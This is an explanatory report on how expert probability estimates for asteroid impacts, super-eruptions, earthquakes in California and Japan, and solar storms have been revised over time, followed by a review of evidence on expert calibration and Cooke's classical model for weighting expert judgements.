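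The James Webb Space Telescope found 2024 YR4 sooner, on 18 and 26 February 2026, and the space agencies ruled out a lunar impact on 5 March. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the asteroid's predicted position along an axis defined for the 2032 encounter, on which a collision with the Moon required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km. The old prediction was −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km, and a bell curve with those values has about 4% of its area in that range. The new prediction is −280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, which puts the collision range 28 standard deviations away. The lunar odds fell from 4.3% to zero even though the prediction moved by only half of the old standard deviation, which is an ordinary error.

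### Apophis in December 2004

The closest precedent is Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, provisionally named 2004 MN4. Astronomers discovered it in June 2004, followed it for two nights and did not see it again until 18 December. Astronomy's *2004 MN4* reports that the odds of it hitting Earth in April 2029 rose from 1 in 300 on 23 December to 1 in 60 the next day and then to 1 in 37, or 2.7%. For another object, AL00667, new observations had cut the chance of impact to zero almost immediately.

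When asteroid 2004 MN4 had an estimated 1 in 60 chance of hitting Earth, three JPL scientists told the public that there was a better than 98% chance that new data would rule out an impact (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004, *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale*). The two figures express the same estimate, and the statement remained reasonable when the odds rose again over the following days.

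*Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* (Binzel, 2004) reports that on 27 December, two astronomers at the Spacewatch observatory in Arizona found faint images of Apophis taken on 15 March. These extended the record of its motion by three months and immediately ruled out the 2029 impact. The alarm had lasted less than a week, compared with about two months for 2024 YR4, because the decisive images already existed and only had to be found.

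A smaller risk of impact in later years took longer to rule out. When an asteroid passes close to Earth, gravity bends its path by an amount that depends on how close it comes, so small differences in its path before the encounter become large ones afterwards. Scientists effectively excluded an impact in 2036 only in January 2013, using observations from 2011 and 2012, according to JPL's *NASA Rules Out Earth Impact in 2036 for Asteroid Apophis* (2013).

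Both record-setting asteroids will miss, but that is almost no evidence of whether the estimated odds were right. If the true chances of impact were 3.1% and 2.7%, there was a 94% probability that both would miss. Astronomers can test the estimates much better by comparing each asteroid's predicted positions with where it turns up.

### How far the first estimate depends on assumptions

With only a few observations, an impact probability also depends on the analyst's prior assumptions about asteroid orbits. The asteroid 2008 TC3, about four metres wide, hit Earth within a day of its discovery, breaking up over Sudan. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) gives the impact probabilities that three different starting assumptions would have produced as observations came in. After four observations over 43 minutes, the probabilities were 63%, 4.4% and 2.4%. After seven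 observations over 99 minutes, all three were 100%.

In *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010), the physicist Germano D'Abramo argues that published odds overstate the danger from newly discovered asteroids. D'Abramo proposes instead dividing the number of asteroids of a given size that hit Earth each year by the number of that size that monitoring systems list as possible impactors each year. For an asteroid as large as Apophis, this gives odds of less than one in a million, compared with the published 1 in 38.

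D'Abramo's ratio is a sensible estimate for someone who knows only that an asteroid is on the list, but much more is known once its orbit has been calculated. Most objects on the list have tiny odds of impact, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the rare one that reaches 1 in 38. Astronomers also had 169 observations of Apophis, spread over six months, by the time its odds reached 1 in 37. The 2008 TC3 results suggest that starting assumptions matter most in the first hours, long before astronomers have that many observations.

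### The risk from all asteroids together

Ruling out an impact by one asteroid does not remove the background risk that another will hit Earth. At its peak, 2024 YR4 was only about two-thirds as likely to hit by 2032 as a random asteroid of similar or greater size, and that larger risk remained after astronomers ruled 2024 YR4 out. Apophis was more unusual for its size, at about ten times the background chance of an impact before 2029.

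Surveys reduce the background risk by finding asteroids and showing that they will miss. D'Abramo gives a rough formula for the average number of impacts per year by asteroids at least D metres wide: 20 × D^(−2.4). For asteroids at least two kilometres wide, that is about one impact every four million years, or a chance of about 1 in 42,000 per century. Before anyone had searched the sky, this long-run average was the best available estimate for the next hundred years.

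A 2008 chart by the astronomer Alan Harris, which D'Abramo reprints, shows that surveys had by then found nearly all near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size and above. If they have found 95% and none of those is on course to hit in the next century, the remaining chance is 5% of 1 in 42,000, or about 1 in 840,000, a revision factor of 0.05. These figures are uncertain because, as D'Abramo warns, estimates of how many asteroids exist can have large errors, but the reduction depends mainly on the share found.

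The average rate of asteroid impacts over millions of years has not changed. The estimate for the coming century fell because astronomers checked most of the asteroids that might hit Earth. The estimate could have risen instead, since by the same figures there was about a 1 in 44,000 chance that astronomers would find a large asteroid heading for Earth.

The search for small asteroids is far less complete, because they are faint and numerous. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that new observatories should find hundreds of thousands more near-Earth asteroids. Some of these will briefly have alarming impact odds, so the public may hear more warnings while the total risk is falling.

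### Why these revisions are orderly

The first reason is that whether an asteroid will hit Earth is already determined. Richard Binzel, who invented the hazard scale astronomers use for public warnings, told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, that "Nature already has settled the question." Sunlight can nudge a small asteroid by warming it unevenly, but de Wit and colleagues found that this added only 5% to the uncertainty about 2024 YR4's position in 2032. The main thing that could have changed the outcome was a mission to deflect or destroy the asteroid.

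Experts also agree on how to turn observations into odds. On the day NASA gave 3.1%, the European Space Agency gave 2.8%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). But *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) describes long discussions between the centres about how much weight to give each observation, although their independent results ended up close together. For very unlikely impacts, differences of a factor of ten between systems are acceptable, according to the Sentry guide. Experts can also miscalculate. In 1998 an astronomer announced that asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028, but D'Abramo notes that the calculation was wrong even on the data available at the time.

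Astronomers know roughly when they will get new evidence. A full moon stopped observations of 2024 YR4 from 9 to 15 February 2025, and the odds of an Earth impact barely moved that week. Faggioli and colleagues projected how the probability might respond to future observations. The odds of it hitting the Moon stayed near 4% from mid-2025 until February 2026 because no telescope was tracking the asteroid, so the steady estimate did not mean the question was nearly settled.

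## How eruption, earthquake and solar storm probabilities were revised

Volcanoes, geological faults and the Sun are about as dangerous now as they were forty years ago, but scientists have revised the odds of a disaster from each, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Most of the large revisions came when someone reanalysed existing records, by correcting the data, choosing a different statistical model or noticing a mistake. Astronomers, by contrast, revise an asteroid's odds when they measure its position again.

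### Super-eruptions

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. Volcanologists call this magnitude 8, from the formula

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7,

so each whole step up the scale means ten times the mass. In 2004, Mason and colleagues estimated that a super-eruption happens once every 45,000 to 714,000 years on average. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, reduced this to a best guess of 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000. The chance of one in the next hundred years therefore went from somewhere between 0.014% and 0.22% to about 0.6%.

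Rougier and colleagues used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. One of its two serious flaws was rounding: far too many of the recorded magnitudes were whole numbers. For 163 eruptions, the original sources gave only a score on an older, whole-number scale. The database listed a score of 6 as magnitude 6.0, although the true value could be anything up to 6.9. Rougier and colleagues suspect that volcanologists also round to the nearest whole number to avoid seeming more precise than they are.

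Rounding eruption magnitudes to the nearest whole number distorts the count if the analyst groups eruptions from 5 to 6, from 6 to 7 and so on. An eruption of magnitude 4.8 is rounded to 5 and wrongly added to the first group, while one of magnitude 5.8 is rounded to 6 and wrongly removed from it. Smaller eruptions are more common, so more are added than removed, and the estimated rate is too high. Rougier and colleagues grouped eruptions from 4.5 to 5.5, from 5.5 to 6.5 and so on, so that rounding usually leaves an eruption in the right group.

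The other flaw was that many eruptions were missing from the record. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and the record is complete, a graph of their running total should be a straight line. The actual graphs get steeper towards the present, because older eruptions are less likely to have left traces that geologists have found. For magnitudes below 7.5, the researchers kept only the recent period in which the line looked straight, mostly the last 2,000 years. Larger eruptions were too rare to discard any, so they kept the full 100,000 years and treated the recorded number as a minimum.

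Finally, Rougier and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to eruptions of all sizes. The database has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, but the curve suggests there were about three times as many, which would mean geologists have yet to identify about eight. They admit that this number seems high, but they think it fits the long gaps in the record.

Mason and colleagues had based their estimate on 42 super-eruptions over 36 million years. Erosion and burial hide many deposits over such a long time, so a simple count underestimates how often super-eruptions occur. Mason and colleagues also did not use smaller eruptions to help estimate the rate of the largest.

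By treating the data better, the same reanalysis raised the estimated rate of the largest eruptions but lowered the rate of somewhat smaller ones. Three earlier studies had put eruptions of magnitude 7 or more at one every 370 to 420 years, and Rougier and colleagues put them at one every 1,200 years. A fourth study had already estimated one every 1,000 to 2,000 years.

The 17,000-year figure is still open to dispute because it assumes that the largest eruptions follow the same curve as smaller ones. If super-eruptions have a different physical cause, smaller eruptions are poor evidence of their frequency. However, eruptions from the past two million years seem to follow one pattern across a millionfold range of sizes, which supports the assumption. Geologists can also test the estimate by looking for the missing eruptions. If they search thoroughly and find none, the estimated rate should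 come down.

The revision does not predict when the next eruption will come. The Daily Mail nevertheless ran a headline claiming that a super-eruption was "much closer than we thought", and the researchers used it as the title of an Imperial College London talk, *Apocalyptic volcanic super eruption that could DESTROY civilisation*.

The danger to humanity also depends on how much an eruption cools the planet. Sulphur from a large eruption forms droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight, but larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw et al., 2024) estimated that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C however much sulphur an eruption releases. The most pessimistic of its four assumptions about droplet size gives about 5°C. Tree rings suggest more than 1.5°C of cooling after some smaller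 eruptions, although they mostly record northern summer temperatures.

These two revisions have opposite effects on the estimated risk. If super-eruptions are ten times as common as people thought but each one is a tenth as likely to cause a global famine, the risk of famine from them stays the same. An estimate made by multiplying several uncertain quantities can stay steady because changes in those quantities cancel out.

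### Earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Area

Since 1988, official groups of scientists have published the probability that a major earthquake will strike the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years. The first group defined "major" as a magnitude of about 7, but since 1999 it has meant magnitude 6.7 or more.

| Published | Period | Probability | Stated range | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
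| 1988 | 1988–2017 | At least 50% | None | First estimate, from two faults |
| 1990 | 30 years | 67% | None | A third fault and new data on fault movement |
| 1999 | 2000–2030 | 70% | ±10 points (one standard deviation) | Five more faults and larger ruptures |
| 2003 | 2003–2032 | 62% | 37–87% | Fuller treatment of the 1906 earthquake's after-effects |
| 2008 | 30 years from 2007 | 63% | 41–84% | More evidence of prehistoric earthquakes |
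| 2015 | 2014–2043 | 72% | 52–94% | Ruptures that spread between faults, and a wider definition |
| 2026 | 30 years | 74.1% | None | More years without a major earthquake |

The Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities produced the estimates from 1988 to 2015, with different members each time. Its *Open-File Report 99-517* gives the 1999 figure, and its *Summary of Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* gives the 2003 figure. The 2008 figure comes from *The Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 2 (UCERF 2)*, by Field, Dawson and colleagues, and the 2015 figure from *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities*, by Field, Biasi and colleagues. The US Geological Survey calculated the latest figure at the request of the San Francisco Chronicle, according to The Inertia.

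From 1990 on, every estimate lies between 62% and 74.1%, even though the methods changed a great deal. But probabilities this high vary less than the earthquake rates they imply. If earthquakes struck at random at a constant rate, 62% would correspond to an average of 0.97 major earthquakes every 30 years and 74.1% to 1.35, a difference of about 40%, compared with only 20% between the probabilities.

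One reason for the stability is that scientists know how fast the Pacific and North American plates slide past each other. The 1999 group required the movement on all the region's faults to add up to between 36 and 43 millimetres a year. With such a limit, if one fault moves less than people thought, others must move more, so the regional total changes little.

Another reason is that some changes happened to cancel out. In 1999 the group added five faults, which should have raised the probability. But it also accounted for the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which relieved stress across the region, and for large, infrequent ruptures, which use up fault movement that would otherwise cause several smaller earthquakes. The estimate rose by only three percentage points.

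In 2003 the group still did not agree on how long the effect of the 1906 earthquake would last. Some evidence suggested that the region was still in this "stress shadow", some that it was emerging, and some that it had already left. The group gave weight to models of all three possibilities, and the estimate fell by eight percentage points.

Part of the later rise from 63% to 72% came from a change of definition. In 2008 the scientists counted an earthquake that began outside the Bay Area and spread into it as a fraction of an earthquake, based on how much of the rupture lay inside, but in 2015 they counted it in full. Under the 2015 definition, the 2008 model gives 67%, so the change accounts for four of the nine percentage points.

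#### Individual faults and the largest earthquakes

Estimates for single faults have been much less stable. Between 2008 and 2015, the probability for the Calaveras fault, east of San Francisco Bay, rose from 8% to 25%. The probability for the San Jacinto fault in southern California was estimated at 61% in 1995, 32% in 2008 and 9% in 2015. Both 2015 figures were outside the 2008 model's ranges of 2–22% for the Calaveras and 14–55% for the San Jacinto.

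The main cause was a new assumption about how faults break. The 2008 model divided faults into long segments and mostly confined each earthquake to one fault. The 2015 model allowed ruptures to start and stop in many more places and to spread from one fault to another. According to *UCERF3* (Field, 2015), this lowered the estimated likelihood of moderate earthquakes in California and raised that of larger ones. A fault can release its built-up strain in many moderate earthquakes or a few very large ones, so more large earthquakes mean fewer moderate ones.

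In the Bay Area, the probabilities of larger earthquakes tended to change more. From the 2008 model to the 2015 model, the probability rose by a factor of 1.08 for magnitude 6.7 and above, 1.27 for 7 and above, 1.61 for 7.5 and above, and 1.95 for 8 and above (from about 2% to 4%). Scientists have seen few of the largest earthquakes, so estimates of their probability depend more on the model.

More research has not made the stated ranges much narrower. The range was 50 percentage points wide in 2003, 43 in 2008 and 42 in 2015. The 2008 forecast combined 480 versions of its model, and the 2015 forecast combined 5,760, because scientists had found more assumptions with reasonable alternatives.

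#### What earthquakes and quiet years do to the forecast

In October 1989, a year after the first report, the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake struck south of San Francisco. According to the USGS, a second working group then reviewed the 1988 findings. Its probability estimate was higher than the first because the group added the Rodgers Creek fault and had better data on how fast faults move. A large earthquake releases strain, which might otherwise be expected to lower the probability.

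No major earthquake has hit the region since the 1990 forecast, which covered 30 years. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because an event given a 67% probability should fail to happen about one time in three. The quiet years have raised the official probability, because in most of these models strain keeps building until a fault breaks. Each new forecast also covers a new 30-year period, so the probability does not shrink because less time is left, as the probability of an event by a fixed date can.

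### Japan's Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough is an undersea trench along Japan's Pacific coast that produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9. At least nine have occurred since 684, usually 100 to 150 years apart, most recently in 1946. A government committee publishes the probability of another within 30 years. Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025) reports that the estimate was 60–70% in 2013, 70% in 2014, 70–80% in 2018 and about 80% in January 2025. The 2025 figure was based on a range of 75–82%, up from 74–81% the year before (AFP, 2025).

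In September 2025 a Japanese government committee replaced its estimate of "about 80%" for the probability of a Nankai Trough megaquake with two ranges, "about 60–90% or higher" and "20–50%". Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives the upper end of the first range more exactly, as 94.5% or higher. No underground event prompted the revision, and The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough* (2025) reports that the committee said the danger had not increased.

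JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, explains the calculation. The earlier estimates relied on a small port, Murotsu, where the ground jumped upwards in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. The committee assumed that a bigger jump released more strain, so the next earthquake would take longer to come. This is called a time-predictable model:

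expected wait = uplift in the last earthquake ÷ yearly build-up of strain, expressed as uplift.

For example, suppose that an earthquake lifts the port by 1.2 metres and that strain builds up at the equivalent of 12 millimetres a year. The next earthquake would be due after 100 years. If the port really rose by 1.5 metres, the wait would be 125 years. An error of 0.3 metres in an old measurement can therefore move the expected date by 25 years, a large shift for a forecast that covers only 30 years.

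The port records do contain such errors. Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports that critics had called the historical documents ambiguous and said construction work might have altered the ground. Strain may also build up unevenly. The committee therefore switched to a model that still uses the size of the last uplift but allows for errors in the data and irregular timing, which gave the range of 60% to 94.5% or higher.

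The second range, 20–50%, comes from the Brownian passage time model, which the committee uses for other earthquakes in Japan. In this model, strain rises steadily with random ups and downs until the fault breaks. The scientists estimate the timing from the dates of past earthquakes alone, without the port data. The probability is lower because the 80 years since the last earthquake is still short compared with the usual interval between earthquakes. Critics had asked whether Nankai's figure was so high only because the committee used a special model for it.

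The committee could not decide which model was scientifically better, so it published both and advised people to focus on the higher range for safety. It also warned against merging the two ranges into one of 20–90%. Tokyo Weekender reports that the mayor of Shizuoka called the result extremely confusing, and that another mayor feared it would make people less prepared for a disaster.

When models disagree, California's scientists instead give each version a weight and publish the average. If the Japanese committee had given its two models equal weight and used the middle of each range, it would have reported about 56%, well below the earlier 80%. The committee was right that the physical danger had not changed, but someone who had relied on the old figure and now finds both models equally credible should lower their estimate.

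The old range of 75–82% left out uncertainty about whether the port data were accurate and whether the time-predictable model was right. The new method builds on studies from 2002 and 2011, according to the STAR-E Project (2025), a Japanese earthquake research programme. The ideas behind the wider range were therefore in print before the committee published its first Nankai probability in 2013.

Unlike the September 2025 restatement, the earlier climb from 60–70% to about 80% was predictable because the probability in these models, as in California, rises with every year that passes without the expected earthquake. Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) reports a similar rise, from about 80% to about 90%, for a trench off the northern island of Hokkaido.

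### Extreme solar storms

In 1859, a burst of material from the Sun caused the Carrington event, one of the strongest magnetic storms on record. A similar storm today could damage power grids and satellites. Researchers often measure such storms by how much they weaken Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas. Several researchers estimate that the Carrington event reached about 850 nanoteslas. The standard index of this weakening goes back to 1957, and the strongest storm since then, in March 1989, reached about 589.

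Riley (2012), in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events*, gave a 12% chance of another storm as strong as the Carrington event within ten years. Moriña and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, gave between 0.46% and 1.88%, and changes in the Sun over those seven years were too small to explain the difference.

The two studies made different assumptions about how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. Riley used a power law, in which doubling the strength always divides the frequency by the same number. Moriña and colleagues found that the typical wait between storms grows exponentially with strength, so adding a fixed number of nanoteslas always divides the frequency by about the same number.

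Suppose each decade has ten storms stronger than 200 nanoteslas and one stronger than 400. Both kinds of curve fit these figures exactly.

| Storms stronger than | Number per decade, power law | Number per decade, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 200 nanoteslas | 10 | 10 |
| 400 nanoteslas | 1 | 1 |
| 600 nanoteslas | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 800 nanoteslas | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Going from 400 to 800 divides the frequency by ten under the power law, because it is one more doubling, and by a hundred under the exponential curve, because it is two more steps of 200. The chance of at least one storm above 800 in a decade is therefore about 10% under the power law and 1% under the exponential curve, which is close to the gap between the published estimates. At 600, the curves differ by only about one storm every 60 years, so it is hard to tell from a few decades of observations which is right.

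*Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) compares estimates from two distributions using real data. With a power law, the estimated chance of a Carrington-sized storm within ten years was 10.3%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 18.7%. With a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, it was 3.0%, with a range of 0.6% to 9.0%. The choice of curve therefore changed the best estimate by more than a factor of three. Both ranges overlap with that of Moriña and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

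### A plain mistake in a published table

Some revisions correct simple mistakes. The Precipice, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a central estimate of one eruption as large as Toba in Indonesia (about magnitude 9) every 80,000 years. The correct figure was one every 800,000 years, which already appeared in one of the book's endnotes. As a result, a table put the chance at 1 in 800 per century when it should have been 1 in 8,000.

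The mistake affected two other claims. Ord had written that a supervolcano was about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century, and he corrected this to more than ten times. He also corrected a comparison with exploding stars from a factor of 3,000 to 300. But his best estimate of the chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years remained about 1 in 10,000, because he had derived it from the correct figure.

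A reader who relied on the table would have had to divide the probability by ten, a bigger change than any in the official Bay Area estimates. A reader could have found the error at any time by comparing the table with the endnote, without new knowledge of volcanoes.

### How large the revisions were

The table below gives the revision factor for each case. The factor for super-eruptions has a wide range because Mason and colleagues gave no single best guess.

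| Estimate | Change | Revision factor | Years between | Main cause | Later figure inside the earlier range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption, per century | 0.014–0.22% to 0.6% | 2.6–42 | 14 | Allowance for missing eruptions | No |
| Bay Area, 1999 to 2003 | 70% to 62% | 0.89 | 4 | After-effects of the 1906 earthquake | Yes |
| Bay Area, 2003 to 2008 | 62% to 63% | 1.02 | 5 | New data and method | Yes |
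| Bay Area, 2008 to 2015 | 63% to 72% | 1.14 | 7 | New rupture model and definition | Yes |
| Bay Area, 2015 to 2026 | 72% to 74.1% | 1.03 | 11 | Time without a major earthquake | Yes |
| Calaveras fault | 8% to 25% | About 3 | 7 | New rupture model and data | No |
| San Jacinto fault | 32% to 9% | About 0.3 | 7 | New rupture model and data | No |
| Nankai, using port data | About 80% to 60–94.5% or higher | 0.75–1.2 | Under 1 | Allowance for data errors | Partly |
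| Nankai, using dates only | About 80% to 20–50% | 0.25–0.6 | Under 1 | Different model | No |
| Carrington-sized storm, per decade | 12% to 0.46–1.88% | 0.04–0.16 | 7 | Thinner tail | Riley's 12% was a single figure |
| Toba-sized eruption, per century | 1 in 800 to 1 in 8,000 | 0.1 | Correction undated | Misprinted figure | The table gave a single figure |

All four "yes" answers come from the Bay Area total, where the stated ranges were wide and plate motion limited the possible estimates. These successes are also not independent of each other. The 2008 scientists said the 2003 group's analysis of uncertainty had guided their own, so the two ranges match closely partly because they share methods.

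The estimates that moved outside their ranges were for single faults, very rare eruptions, or a trench where the committee had relied on one model. In each case, the earlier range had left out an assumption that later proved important. Large revisions attract more attention than small ones, so these cases are not a random sample, and the table can't show how often hazard estimates change by a factor of three or ten.

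## How expert elicitation has held up outside AI

Several natural hazard estimates moved outside the ranges that scientists had published with them. Similarly, when researchers in many fields compared specialists' ranges with the true values, the values fell outside far more often than the specialists expected. A few panels have also answered the same question twice, which shows more directly how much a group's estimate moves.

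### How often the truth falls outside the range

In a typical elicitation, an expert gives a 5th and a 95th percentile for some quantity. About 10% of true values should fall outside these ranges, but in many studies about half do. Experts do not reliably do better than novices on this measure. Their ranges tend to be centred closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects can cancel out.

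The best evidence about working specialists comes from a database that began at Delft University of Technology. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, analysed 6,864 estimates by 530 experts, from 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, food poisoning and air traffic control. Only 27% of the experts passed a standard test that a well-calibrated expert should pass about 95% of the time. Most of the others gave ranges that were too narrow. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 ranges from older studies in the same collection, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The amount of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions, so no single correction would suit everyone.

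Forecasters of AI catastrophe usually give a single probability, not a range. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested more than 60,000 such judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to judging false statements to be true (false positives). Two minutes of training improved their answers, so at least part of the problem is easy to fix.

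### Cooke's classical model

If most experts are poorly calibrated but some are not, it may help to find the well-calibrated ones and rely mainly on them. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a procedure for doing this, now known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works.

The analyst first writes roughly ten seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. In one elicitation on food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The experts answer the seed questions and the questions of interest in the same way, usually by giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

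The analyst then gives each expert a calibration score. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure the mismatch as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table works this out for two imaginary experts who each answer ten seed questions.

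| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For example, an estimate that 5% to 10% of a population is exposed to a hazard is more informative than an estimate of 3% to 90%. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.

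Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Even if Expert B's answers were three times as informative as Expert A's, A would get more than 99% of the weight.

Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a narrow range that the experts themselves think very unlikely to contain the truth. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533 positive samples, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

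### Whether performance weights help on new questions

Weights that fit the seed questions well may not work on other questions. Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions of real interest, so they hold back some of the seed questions to test the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high.

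The advantage came from narrower forecasts. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A plain average of the experts' distributions was well calibrated, even though about three-quarters of individual experts failed the calibration test. When experts disagree, their combined distribution is wider than most of their own, which makes up for much of their overconfidence.

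Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, used the others to set the weights, and checked the forecast for the omitted question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

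Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads exactly half the time. Their records are equally good, so they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one toss that landed tails, the expert who favours heads has the better record on the remaining tosses and gets more weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of tails. Leaving out a toss that landed heads likewise makes the forecast for heads too low. With larger test sets, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights performed better in 26 of 33 studies, although in one, on surgical procedures, they performed worse whatever the size of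 the test set.

Another criticism is that experts may not differ enough for the weights to matter. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found less variation between experts than between questions, and concluded that choosing experts by their seed answers may gain little. To test whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences are therefore real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain them in about a fifth.

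Much of this favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors, and it shows only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) say that one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on seed questions also predicts performance on the questions of interest. They advise analysts to ask both in exactly the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other.

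The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. A different choice of seed questions could therefore change a panel's combined estimate a good deal, even if no expert changed their mind.

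### Physical constants and heavy tails

Physicists also underestimate their errors, even when they are measuring something that does not change. Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012), a reprint of their 1986 paper, compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. About 2% of the new values should have been more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones, but many more were.

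Measurements of the speed of light also show that a steady estimate can be wrong. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 km per second, give or take 4, and remarked that the figure had at last settled down after a hectic history. The measurements of the 1930s had agreed well with each other, but about ten years later new methods moved the value to roughly 299,792, a change of four times the stated uncertainty.

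*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found the same problem in a much larger dataset of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. If errors were normally distributed, two measurements would disagree by more than five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common as that, because the distribution of errors had heavy tails.

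Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, explains how heavy tails can arise. Even if each person's errors follow a bell curve, people misjudge how wide their own curve is, and some misjudge it badly. Their ranges are far too narrow, and they account for most of the very large errors. Shlyakhter describes the amount of misjudgement with a single number, u, which is zero if everyone states their uncertainty correctly. When u is at least 1, the chance of an error larger than x standard deviations, for x of 3 or more, is roughly

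exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

A value of about 1 fits measurements in nuclear and particle physics, while a value of about 3 fits both the United Nations' 1972 projections of national populations in 1985 and American projections of energy production and use in 1990.

| Size of error | Normal distribution | Physical measurements (u = 1) | Population and energy projections (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 10% | 33% |
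| Over 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 2% | 16% |

An error of more than three standard deviations is about 37 times as likely in physical measurements as the normal distribution implies, and about 120 times as likely in the projections.

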